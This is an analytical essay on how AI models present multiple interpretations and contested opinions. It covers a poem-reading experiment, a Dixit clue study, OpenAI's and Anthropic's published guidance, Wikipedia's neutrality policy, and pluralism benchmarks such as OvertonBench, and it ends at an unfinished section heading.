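Hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation, is an older tradition that explains why a poem has several legitimate readings. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Computational Hermeneutics*, starting from the idea that a work has meaning only in a context. A reader today experiences *Huckleberry Finn* differently than an American did in the 1880s. Communities also make sense of things in different ways, so several readings can be valid at once.

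Kommers and colleagues explain why these readings conflict by drawing on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's idea that meaning arises from the interaction between a reader's background and the work. The background and the work each have countless features that might matter, and nobody can consider every combination. Readers who take a feminist or postcolonial approach make the task manageable by deciding in advance which features to look at, but readers who choose other features will reach different conclusions.

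Readers also go back and forth between the parts of a work and the whole, a process known as the hermeneutic circle. Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B", one of the poems in the experiment, shows how this can lead two readers to support different interpretations with the same lines. A Black student writes to a white instructor that each is part of the other, and near the end adds that the instructor is "somewhat more free". A reader who starts from the first statement may take the poem as a claim to a shared American identity, which the second statement qualifies. Another may start from the second, decide that the poem is about inequality, and then read the first as a challenge.

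Some readings are still better than others. Hermeneutics also covers how to justify an interpretation, and a reader who thought the instructor was the speaker would be wrong. Gallie took a similar view of contested concepts.

Kommers and colleagues recommend that tests of models run over several exchanges, include people as well as machines, and take account of the cultural context. The poem experiment follows the second recommendation, since it measured what readers did with the interpretations and how they felt afterwards. It did not allow any exchange, because participants saw texts prepared in advance and couldn't ask about them.

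### How the experiment worked

Zhi and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific and published their analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned 141 people to work without AI, 115 to see one AI interpretation of each poem, and 144 to see three. Everyone read Hughes's poem, Linda Pastan's "Love Poem" and Marilyn Nelson's "Dusting", in random order.

Participants first read each poem alone. On the next page they had to find a distinctive word or phrase, a line that reveals the poet's voice, and an element of style such as repetition, and explain in two or three sentences what each contributed to the poem. GPT-4o had written the AI interpretations by following the same instructions, so participants saw a completed version of their own assignment. Those with three interpretations saw one immediately and had to click a button to see each of the others.

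Two graders with English degrees marked whether each feature was correct (0 or 1) and scored the quality of the interpretation and the writing from 1 to 5. On a sample that both marked, they agreed on 85.4% of the features, and the correlation between their quality scores was 0.76. Participants rated their appreciation of the poem, their enjoyment and their confidence in interpreting it (self-efficacy) from 1 to 7.

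The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of help compared with no AI.

| Measure | One interpretation | Three interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct feature (0–1) | +0.048 | +0.051 |
| Quality of interpretation (1–5) | +0.865 | +0.593 |
| Quality of writing (1–5) | +1.035 | +0.784 |
| Appreciation (log-odds) | +0.899 | −0.070, not significant |
| Enjoyment (log-odds) | +0.969 | −0.248, not significant |
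| Self-efficacy (log-odds) | +0.900 | −0.352, not significant |

The last three rows use a different unit because the statistical model for ratings estimates the odds of giving a higher rating. An effect of 0.969 multiplies those odds by *e*^0.969, or about 2.64. If a participant had a 50% chance of rating their enjoyment above some point on the scale, one interpretation would raise it to about 73%. The average ratings rose more modestly, from 5.49 without AI to 5.91 with one interpretation for enjoyment, and from 5.43 to 5.99 for appreciation.

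One interpretation was clearly better than three for pleasure, since the two groups' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on any of the three pleasure ratings. The evidence on performance is weaker. One interpretation had a slightly smaller effect than three on finding a correct feature, and the intervals for the other two performance measures overlap, although Zhi and colleagues write that one interpretation had the larger effect on every measure.

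Copying explains part of the improvement. Among participants shown one AI interpretation, 15.4% of answers were identical to the AI's. These answers averaged 3.56 for interpretation, compared with 1.65 in the group without AI, and account for about a third of the one-interpretation group's gain. The remaining answers averaged about 2.3, so people who wrote something of their own also did better than the group without AI, though they still scored below 3, the graders' score for average work.

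### Readers with and without humanities courses

About half the participants had taken at least one humanities course at college. Those who had and those who hadn't both wrote better interpretations with AI help, but the two groups rated the experience differently.

| Average rating (1–7) | No AI | One interpretation | Three interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, no course | 5.36 | 5.96 | 5.33 |
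| Enjoyment, course | 5.63 | 5.86 | 5.41 |
| Self-efficacy, no course | 5.34 | 5.92 | 5.35 |
| Self-efficacy, course | 5.85 | 5.92 | 5.31 |

A single interpretation significantly raised appreciation, enjoyment and self-efficacy among people who had not taken a course. It did not significantly change any of these among people who had, and three interpretations lowered their self-efficacy.

One explanation is that a worked example reassures people who doubt they can read a poem, while those who already feel able don't need it. When given one interpretation, both groups were equally confident. But the researchers compared conditions within each group separately, which can't by itself show that the effect differed between the groups. Having taken a single college course is also a crude measure of experience, because it groups people who took one introductory class with those who have literature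 degrees.

### What readers did with the interpretations

Many participants ignored some or all of the AI's help. Participants given three interpretations looked at only the first in 42.1% of cases (a case is one person working on one poem) and opened all three in 45.6%. Participants said they had not used the AI in 54.8% of cases with one interpretation and 47.0% of cases with three.

People who said they hadn't used the single interpretation still wrote better answers than the group without AI, scoring 2.19 against 1.65. They also enjoyed the poems most, with an average rating of 6.11. Perhaps they learned from the example what a good answer looks like and then wrote their own. Their results count against the strongest version of the ambiguity collapse argument, in which a ready-made meaning stops people thinking. That version may still describe the participants who copied everything, whose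 enjoyment averaged only 4.96. But people who were already bored may have been more likely to copy, so copying needn't have caused the low ratings.

Some participants found three interpretations discouraging. One wrote of the AI's understanding, "I just couldn't compete," and another felt that the AI had left nothing more to say. Zhi and colleagues conclude that "less is more" and suggest that merely seeing the buttons for further interpretations may have done harm. They point out that participants who looked at only one of the three did worse and enjoyed the task less than participants who were given only one.

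That comparison is weaker than it looks. People who don't click may be less interested in the task to begin with, whereas the group with a single interpretation includes everyone. The researchers also generated the single interpretation separately from the set of three, so the two groups did not read the same text. With only three poems, one unusually helpful or daunting text could affect the averages.

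### Did the three interpretations disagree?

The three interpretations probably did not contradict each other. Zhi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for distinct interpretations and say that these identified different stylistic features, but not that they reached different conclusions about what a poem means.

The quoted answers about Pastan's poem, which compares love to a flooding creek, show how little the task required answers to conflict. The AI chose the phrase "dangerous banks" and explained it as the risk at the edges of a relationship. A participant chose "every scruple" and wrote that love sweeps away doubts as well as objects. A reader can accept both answers without changing their mind about the poem. Three answers like these support one reading, whereas the two readings of Hughes's poem differ on what it is about.

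So the experiment compared one completed assignment with three, and it provides little evidence about the effect of disclosing a disagreement. The results might have been quite different if the interpretations had conflicted. A participant who felt that the AI had said everything might have been relieved to learn that informed readers disagree, because there would still be something to decide. Another might have found the conflict confusing and given up.

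The setting also differs from an ordinary conversation with a model. Participants had to write answers for an hour and hadn't asked for help, which may explain why some saw the AI as a competitor. Someone who has just read a poem and asks a model what it means has no written assignment to compare with the model's answer.

A direct test could use the same materials. Researchers would write one interpretation of each poem and give it to every group. One group would see only that interpretation, another would also get two observations that agree with it, and a third would also get two readings that contradict it. A fourth group could read a single answer of the same length that mentions the main alternative, the format a chatbot would be most likely to use.

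### A game that rewards ambiguity

Another team with the same first author as *Computational Hermeneutics* set out to measure ambiguity collapse. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) uses the parlour game Dixit, played with cards showing surreal pictures. One player, the storyteller, chooses a card and gives a clue to it. The others each pick a card from their own hands that might fit the clue. The players shuffle the chosen cards, and everyone but the storyteller votes on which was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some voters, but not all, find the right card, so a good clue is neither too obvious nor too vague.

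The researchers took 350 rounds from an online version of the game and had six models write clues for the same cards. For a card with a cloaked figure in a wintry scene, the human clue was "Let it go", the title of a song from the film *Frozen*. Three of the four other players found the card. One model wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak", which fits only one card on the table.

Raters scored each clue from 1 to 3 on four scales. For calibration, 1 meant too vague, 2 about right and 3 too specific. Situatedness measured how much cultural knowledge a player would need, from none (1) to knowledge of a particular subculture (3). The other two scales measured how literal and how figurative the clue was. Five of the researchers rated 150 clues without being told which came from people. Their ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.859 on every scale.

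| Average rating (1–3) | Human clues | Model clues |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.93 | 2.39 |
| Situatedness | 1.82 | 1.15 |
| Literalness | 1.55 | 2.21 |
| Figurativeness | 2.37 | 1.94 |

These model clues came from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and only Qwen's were significantly more specific than the human ones. Kommers and colleagues then used two Gemini models as raters to compare all six models on 4,200 clues. When the prompt contained only the rules, all six models wrote overly specific clues more often than people did. Both raters marked 28% of Gemma's clues as too specific and 93% of those from GLM-4.6V-Flash, compared with 2% of the human clues.

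A second prompt told the models to consider how other players would interpret the clue and to prefer figurative or abstract language. Every model became less specific, and Gemma's clues were about right in 98% of rounds, almost the same rate as people's. But the prompt did not make the models draw on shared culture. Only 3.9% of model clues relied on cultural knowledge, compared with 43% of human clues. GLM's clue for the wintry card became "The lone wanderer in the vast, silent expanse", which is figurative but refers to nothing in particular.

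Part of this gap may come from the set-up. Human storytellers chose their own cards, often with a clue already in mind, while the models had to use the cards they were given. The models had no information about the other players, and an allusion works only if the audience knows the source. The models were also limited to between 9 and 35 billion parameters, and Kommers and colleagues expect that larger models could handle the game without changes to it.

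We can also learn little from the calibration scores about how a model should explain a poem. In Dixit, one card is right, and the storyteller tries to hide it from some of the players. Someone who asks about a poem wants help, so the answer should usually be specific. If the poem has several readings, the answer needs to state them rather than be vague enough to allow them all. Gemma's "Lost in quiet contemplation" was well calibrated as a clue, but it would be useless as a comment on a poem.

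The missing cultural references matter more, because an interpretation often depends on one. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) gives an example from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". An old woman reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the new Jerusalem. A model that described only the streets and the weather would miss the allusion to the Book of Revelation, and so miss both readings the paper discusses. One connects the heavenly city with the woman's approaching death, and the other finds gentle comedy in the idea of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen.

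### How many readings to give, and in what order

The two readings of Blixen's story can both be right, so an answer can combine them. The number of interpretations in an answer should depend on how many real disagreements there are, not on how many observations a model can make. The dispute over Hughes's poem calls for two interpretations, but three compatible points about Pastan's creek belong in one. Counting the views in an answer is useful only after someone has decided which of them differ.

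Hershcovich and colleagues propose a way to choose which readings to include. They distinguish agreeing with an interpretation from judging it to be well supported, and would have experts separately assess whether an answer contains errors, how well it connects its evidence to its reading, and how plausible the reading is. This would admit a minority reading with good evidence and exclude a popular one that misquotes the poem. They have not yet tested whether experts can make these judgements reliably.

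For a short answer about a poem, it seems sensible to lead with the best-supported reading and then give the main alternative, with the line it rests on. Asked what "Theme for English B" is about, a model might say:

"The poem is mainly a claim to belong. The student tells a white instructor that each is part of the other, and that this is what being American means. Some readers put more weight on the end, where the student calls the instructor 'somewhat more free', and see it as a protest against inequality."

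The experiment gives some support for starting with one developed reading, which helped people write better answers and made the poems more enjoyable for those with the least training. It also suggests putting the alternative in the text of the answer, because participants often left the second and third interpretations unopened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose either showing interpretations side by side or letting users switch between a best guess and the alternatives. With a switch, many users might never see the alternatives.

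Users may also give the first reading more weight than it deserves. The experiment didn't vary the order of conflicting readings, so we can't tell from it how large this effect is. This does little harm when one reading of a poem has better support. It does more harm on a question such as whether bullfighting is art, where the sides disagree about what matters and a model that began with Lorca's view would seem to endorse it. The answer to such a question could open with the disagreement and offer a verdict only if the user asks for one. If the user wants to know what Spaniards think, the order should follow the survey results.

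Some people would rather work out a poem for themselves. Zhi and colleagues suggest holding back the AI's interpretation until the reader has spent time with the text, or offering only a starting point. A model could do this by pointing to the line about freedom and asking what the user makes of it.

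## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do when views differ

A developer's written rules partly determine how a model presents several readings of a poem, or whether it gives a verdict on bullfighting. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. Both companies want their models to state established facts plainly, describe contested views fairly and, by default, withhold their opinions on divisive moral questions. The rules are much less clear about how to answer "Is bullfighting art?", which mixes taste, interpretation and morality.

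### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default in the first Model Spec, from 2024. The company later moved away from this default. In one example from the version of 27 October 2025, a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The model should argue for taxes, and "I'm not here to convince you!" is a wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025).

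That version sorts questions by kind and has a different rule for each.

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Is the Earth flat? | Give the answer with the strongest evidence |
| Personal taste | "I like anchovy ice cream, what do you think about that?" | Chat about it and respect the user's taste |
| Moral question | Should euthanasia be legal? | Describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance |
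| Violation of fundamental human rights | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong |

When a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones, make the strongest case for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". It must not steer users by emphasising some views and omitting others, and it should never avoid a topic just because it is controversial.

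OpenAI also asks for context and respect when the model describes "less mainstream" cultural, religious or political traditions. Its example is the *jirga*, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions the criticism that some rulings conflict with human rights standards, while a bad answer says that modern courts should replace them. The example is sensible, but "less mainstream" depends on where the reader lives, since jirgas are mainstream in villages that use them to settle disputes.

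OpenAI's rule on objectivity has what the company calls user-level authority, so a user or developer can switch it off, but only explicitly. Weaker rules, called guidelines, can also be overridden implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. Objectivity isn't a guideline, so the model shouldn't answer as a bullfighting aficionado just because a user writes in Spanish or mentions a love of bullfights.

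OpenAI has updated the Spec three times since then. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 December 2025, mainly about teenagers, and one on 18 August 2026, which clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. The third, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

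That rewrite kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms and a section on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. These additions could conflict on cultural questions. If a model remembers that a user lives in Seville, it may reasonably mention local bullfights, but it shouldn't assume the user approves of them.

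The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Some older examples have the same weakness. "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" shows that a model shouldn't invent a controversy, but few real questions are that easy.

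A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall, but an overall score doesn't show how well they did on contested questions.

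### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) relies less on rules for particular questions and more on explaining what good judgement looks like. According to Anthropic's article *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce some of the training data.

Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side of a dispute. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. It should be willing to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who do hold it would recognise.

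This reticence applies mainly to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude should state clear facts even when they are unwelcome. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and considers it a form of dishonesty to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy.

Anthropic wants Claude to behave in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews could accept, and to be wary of making the world more uniform. Its 2023 constitution, a list of short principles, treated cultural differences mostly as a matter of avoiding offence. One principle was that the model should prefer the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. That would help little with questions about the niqab, because people in that audience disagree about it.

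Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. This difference affects where a model has to use judgement on cultural opinion questions. OpenAI's model has to decide whether "Is bullfighting art?" is a question of taste or morality, because different rules apply to each, while Claude has to decide whether the subject is divisive enough that a fair-minded professional would withhold an opinion. Anthropic has no separate rule for taste, but the best paella in Valencia is not a hot-button issue, so Claude should be free to recommend one.

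### Wikipedia's rule on weight

Wikipedia's volunteer editors worked on the same problem long before ChatGPT. The site's neutral point of view policy requires them to represent every side of a dispute fairly and not to state or imply that one side is correct. They do this largely by attributing opinions. An article shouldn't call bullfighting barbaric, but it can report that an animal-rights party does. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, explained in an early version of the policy why this works: "What people believe is a matter of objective fact".

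Editors treat views fairly by giving each one weight in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, not by giving them all equal space. The policy explicitly excludes a view's prevalence among the general public as a measure. Wales also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and that it should be easy to name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A view held by a tiny minority usually doesn't belong in the article.

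This could produce a different answer about bullfighting than OpenAI's rule. OpenAI also mentions reliable sources, but "level of acceptance" suggests counting people, and most Spaniards feel no attachment to bullfights. Wikipedia's editors would look at what scholars and critics have published. Many of the people who write at length about bullfighting love it, so its defenders might get more space than their share of the population would justify. They would certainly pass the test for a significant minority, since they include someone as prominent as García Lorca.

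Wikipedia treats taste much as it treats politics. Editors may report how experts and the public received a novel, and they should outline its common interpretations, but they may not call it a masterpiece in the encyclopedia's own voice. This approach suits an article that everyone reads in the same form better than it suits a chatbot, which people may ask for personal advice, such as which of two novels to take on holiday. Editors can also spend weeks on a public discussion page arguing about how much weight to give each view, while a model has to decide within seconds and usually doesn't explain its decision.

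### What the rules leave open

Under all three sets of rules, a model shouldn't offer "two sides" on a factual question, such as whether Spanish law protects bullfighting. The rules are less clear about whose views count on whether bullfighting is art.

OpenAI's rule depends on how widely each view is accepted, so the answer changes with the population measured. Among all Spaniards, no more than 22% identify with bullfighting, so its defenders would get about a fifth of the space. If the population is people who have watched many bullfights, as Hume's standard might suggest, defenders would get most of it. Even among all Spaniards, the proportions depend on the poll question. Only 48% would end bullfighting's legal protection, and neither poll figure measures how many people consider it art.

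Another approach is to ignore the size of each side. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, considers the concept of objectivity too incoherent to be useful and points out that a machine can deceive people using only true facts. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) instead proposes "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides.

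Suppose that opponents of bullfighting make up 78% of a population and fans the other 22%. One answer is mostly about cruelty, and 90% of opponents but only 30% of fans consider it fair. Another gives each side's best argument equal room, and 70% of both groups consider it fair. The first answer has more supporters overall,

0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 30% ≈ 77%,

against 70% for the second. Stray's rule would still choose the second, because it satisfies both sides equally.

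This is attractive when a majority could otherwise decide what is fair to a minority. But it requires clearly defined sides, and someone who thinks bullfighting is an art but should stop belongs to neither. The rule also gives a lot of power to people who are hard to please. If no more than 20% of fans would ever call an answer fair, equal approval would require an answer that only 20% of opponents accept, even when a better one is available.

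Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how small a minority can be and still deserve a mention. Asking whether leaving out a view would give the user a wrong idea about what they asked seems better than setting a fixed percentage. One per cent of Spaniards is nearly half a million people, yet a three-sentence summary of public opinion can leave them out without misleading anyone. On an interpretive question, a reading that only one scholar has defended may be worth including because it explains something the popular readings don't.

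The rules are least clear about which questions are matters of taste and which are moral. Anchovy ice cream is clearly a matter of taste and euthanasia a moral question, but many cultural opinion questions fall between them. Two of OpenAI's examples suggest different approaches. The model should answer "Absolutely!" to "Is it ok to celebrate Independence Day?", and OpenAI treats adding a passage about the nation's failings as a mistake. But when asked whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the model should give the advantages of each.

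A Spaniard who asks "Is it OK to go to a bullfight?" could get either treatment. The dog example seems to fit better, since the main objection to bullfights is harm to an animal. The Independence Day example is a useful warning in other cases. For example, a user who asks whether to wear a traditional dress to a cousin's wedding probably doesn't want a discussion of the politics of national costume.

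### Four requests about bullfighting

Much of the uncertainty disappears once the user makes a more specific request. To "What do Spaniards think?", a model could reply:

"In a 2025 Sigma Dos poll, 78% of Spaniards, including most conservative voters, said they did not identify with bullfighting. Respondents were much more divided on its legal protection, which 48% wanted to end."

OpenAI's rule for factual questions and Wales's remark about belief both support this answer. The model can report that a majority opposes bullfighting without taking a position on it. Giving fans and opponents equal space would be false balance, even though the subject is controversial.

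"What does it mean to its followers?" is a request for one group's perspective:

Many followers of bullfighting see it as an art in which the matador gives rhythm and form to a dangerous animal's charge. For some it is also a ritual about facing death, or the centre of their town's yearly festival. Followers disagree about which matadors and styles deserve admiration.

The closest rule is OpenAI's on describing traditions with context and respect. The good answer about jirgas also mentions criticism, but that user asked about the institution in general, while this user asked only about followers. Phrases such as "many followers see" already make clear whose view it is. The last sentence guards against stereotyping, the main risk of steerable pluralism.

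For "Argue that it is art", the answer can drop the attribution:

"Bullfighting is an art because the matador composes something out of movement, as a dancer does, but with a partner who is trying to kill him. Every pass has a traditional form, and the great matadors make the form their own. The bull's death doesn't disqualify it, since tragedies have always shown their audiences death, and in bullfighting the death is real."

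OpenAI tells its models to present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum when asked, and Anthropic wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for views it doesn't share. In OpenAI's examples, an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys has no warning, while an argument that Stalin was a good leader begins by noting that his regime killed millions. A request for the case for bullfighting is closer to the building example, because the user knows they have asked for one side and bullfighting is legal in Spain. An opponent who asked for the case against it should get an equally wholehearted answer.

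"What do you think?" is the hardest request. One possible answer separates the question about art from the moral one:

"I'd call it an art because of the skill and the traditional form, though people who know it well disagree. Being an art doesn't make it right. I'd rather give you the best arguments for and against continuing it than try to sway you."

The last sentence follows both companies' guidance on divisive moral questions, but the first has weaker support. When a user asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance allows either "I don't have any opinions on that" or a summary of both sides, neither of which gives a verdict. Constantin reports that under the 2026 version a model can take a side when asked. However, arguing an assigned side, as in the previous request, is different from giving one's own opinion, and permission for one doesn't clearly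 extend to the other. On a strict reading, an OpenAI model should leave out its verdict on art too, though it could keep that verdict if it treated the question as one of taste.

### Should a model give its own view?

The main argument for reticence is that so many people use the same model. If a newspaper critic calls bullfighting an art, readers can find another critic who disagrees. If a model gives the same verdict to ten million people and 1% of them change their minds, it has moved 100,000 people in one direction. OpenAI writes that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and Anthropic also worries that Claude's nudges could have an outsized effect on society.

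There is some evidence that a model's opinions influence its users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side argued for that side more often, and their own opinions leaned towards it in a survey afterwards. The assistant suggested words without any notice that it favoured a side, so the study supports rules against hidden steering more strongly than rules against giving an opinion when a user asks for one.

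With questions of taste, the worry is that people's tastes will narrow. Models already repeat themselves, as they did when they brought up *seblak* whenever someone asked about West Java. If a model recommends the same restaurant to every visitor to Valencia, the others lose customers for no good reason, and the visitors all come home with the same idea of paella. A model can address this without staying silent, by asking what the user likes, giving reasons that the user can reject, or recommending different places to different people.

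Reticence doesn't remove a model's influence either. Summarising three views means choosing which three to include, what order to put them in and whose words to use. The user may not notice these choices, whereas "I'd call it an art" is at least recognisable as an opinion. Defenders of reticence can answer that a biased summary is a reason to write better summaries, and that a reader who has seen several arguments is better able to resist the model's influence than one who has seen only a verdict. That is usually true if the arguments are good.

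Critics also object that declining to answer can be dishonest. "I don't have any opinions on that" is misleading if the model would choose the same side nine times out of ten when forced to choose. Durmus and colleagues found such leanings, including an overwhelming preference for democracy over a strong economy. OpenAI suggests that the model flip an imaginary coin if a user insists that it pick a side, but this doesn't show the user how the model leans. Anthropic's approach is more candid because Claude can decline to share a view while admitting that it has one. That may frustrate users, but if they know a leaning exists, they can watch for it in the model's summary.

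False balance is a weaker objection to the rules as written, since both companies forbid it on matters of fact. The objection is stronger on matters of taste, where a model may present two options as equally good because doing so is safe. For example, "Some people prefer the first restaurant and others prefer the second" is almost certainly true, but it doesn't help someone decide where to eat.

The evidence on what users prefer is mixed and mostly concerns politics. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare models' answers to political questions. Participants saw most models as leaning left, and saw less slant when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. This supports balanced answers on American politics, where many users suspect a model of favoring the other political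 side. It may not apply to questions about a poem, since the poetry readers who enjoyed themselves most had received a single interpretation.

According to OpenAI's release notes, a March 2026 update to its GPT-5.3 Instant model cut back on "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Users apparently disliked both hedging and excessive certainty, though the notes include no figures and don't separate opinion questions from other questions.

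The case for reticence is strongest when the user's opinion affects other people and the user can't easily test the model's advice. Whether Spain should ban bullfighting is such a question, because voters decide it together and their decision also affects the bulls. Trying stinky tofu affects only the user, who will know within a minute if the advice was bad. A model that answers "Yes, start with a small fried piece" gives its own view, but the user can still reject it.

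## Measuring whether an answer covers the views people hold

OpenAI wants its models to describe the significant views on a contested question. To check whether an answer does that, a researcher needs a list of the views people hold and a way to match the answer to it. Several teams have built such tests and found that models' answers often leave out more than half of the listed views, but the scores depend heavily on how the researchers divided opinion into views and whose opinions they collected.

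### Coverage and validity

Two measures come from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works on how models can represent disagreement. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that an answer includes. Validity is the share of the views in an answer that people do hold or regard as defensible. If *H* is the set of views people hold and *A* the set of views in the answer, then

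coverage = |*A* ∩ *H*| / |*H*| and validity = |*A* ∩ *H*| / |*A*|,

where |*A* ∩ *H*| is the number of views that appear in both.

Suppose the people of a town hold five views about whether bullfighting is art. Half say it is cruelty that no skill excuses, 30% say it is an art, 10% a popular show, 5% a ritual and 5% a sport. A model's answer gives the town's three most common views and three others that nobody there holds. Coverage is 60%, because the answer includes three of the town's five views, and validity is 50%, because people in the town hold three of the answer's six views. If we weight each view by the share of people who hold it, coverage is 50 + 30 + 10 = 90%.

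| Answer | Coverage | Validity | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six views, including the three most common | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Only the most common view | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| The two most common views | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Twenty views, including all five | 100% | 25% | 100% |

A model can raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, because wrong guesses don't lower that score. It can get a perfect validity score by giving one safe view. Weighted coverage gives more credit for popular views. A model gets 80% for including two of them, so a developer has little reason to care about the people who see a ritual or a sport. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting coverage together with validity, removing paraphrases of the same view, and checking separately whether rare views are missing.

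All three figures also depend on how finely a researcher divides opinion. If she merged "ritual" and "sport" into one view, the same six-view answer would cover 3/4 of the town's views instead of 3/5. Using a model to count the views doesn't solve this, since models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in the tests reported in *PERSPECTRA* (2026). The figures also don't measure whether an answer tells the user how common each view is, as matching survey distributions does.

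### OvertonBench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by asking people whether an answer represented them. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 about American politics and 45 about values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?" and "Should children look after parents in their old age?" The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each person three questions, so about 60 people answered each one.

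Participants wrote down their own view and then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers used these votes to cluster participants who agreed and disagreed with the same statements. A cluster counted as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from outside it, so the clusters reflect differences of opinion.

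On gun control, for example, the researchers found six clusters. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which together contained about two thirds of the participants, so its coverage was 0.33 and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest model | 0.35–0.42 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
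| Covering one cluster per question (the largest, if weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Counting a cluster if any of the eight models covered it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The weighted scores look poor compared with the third row. A model that satisfied only the largest cluster on every question would have scored higher than every model except DeepSeek V3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large cluster may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

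The benchmark provides less evidence about which model is best. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score overall but the lowest on the political questions, where o4-mini came first. Only Google's Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average on unweighted coverage.

Some of the clusters are also very small. The question about gay conversion therapy produced 13 clusters, one of which held most of the participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two clusters containing 82% of participants, and o4-mini covered five containing 87%. The three extra clusters contained three people, about 5% of participants, yet they raised coverage from 0.15 to 0.38. A cluster of one person with an unusual combination of votes can therefore affect the score as much as a cluster that holds most of the participants.

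The threshold of 4 may penalize even-handed answers. An answer with an average rating of 3.9 in every cluster would have zero coverage. When the researchers tried thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the typical Kendall correlation with the original ranking was 0.64. With eight models, that means about five of the 28 pairs of models changed order.

Coverage is also different from seeming neutral. Among seven models that American raters had already judged for political slant, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (*r* = −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the result makes sense because a bland answer can avoid offending either party without expressing anyone's view.

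### How well a judge model replaces the participants

Surveying 1,208 people for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They gave it what a participant had written and how that participant had rated other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from using the participant's average rating of other answers.

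The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores from human ratings and those from the judge. The researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, recalculated all the scores, and repeated this for each model in turn. Seven of the eight models kept their human ratings every time, which made a high correlation likely. If we rank the models by their eight predicted scores instead, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68. The judge might help a developer discard weak candidates, but it can't yet replace the participants.

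This method has already been used to score newer models. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 did fairly well on the political questions (0.35 and 0.33), and Gemini 3 Pro got the lowest score of any model (0.19), although the judge was also a Gemini model.

### Training a model to cover more views

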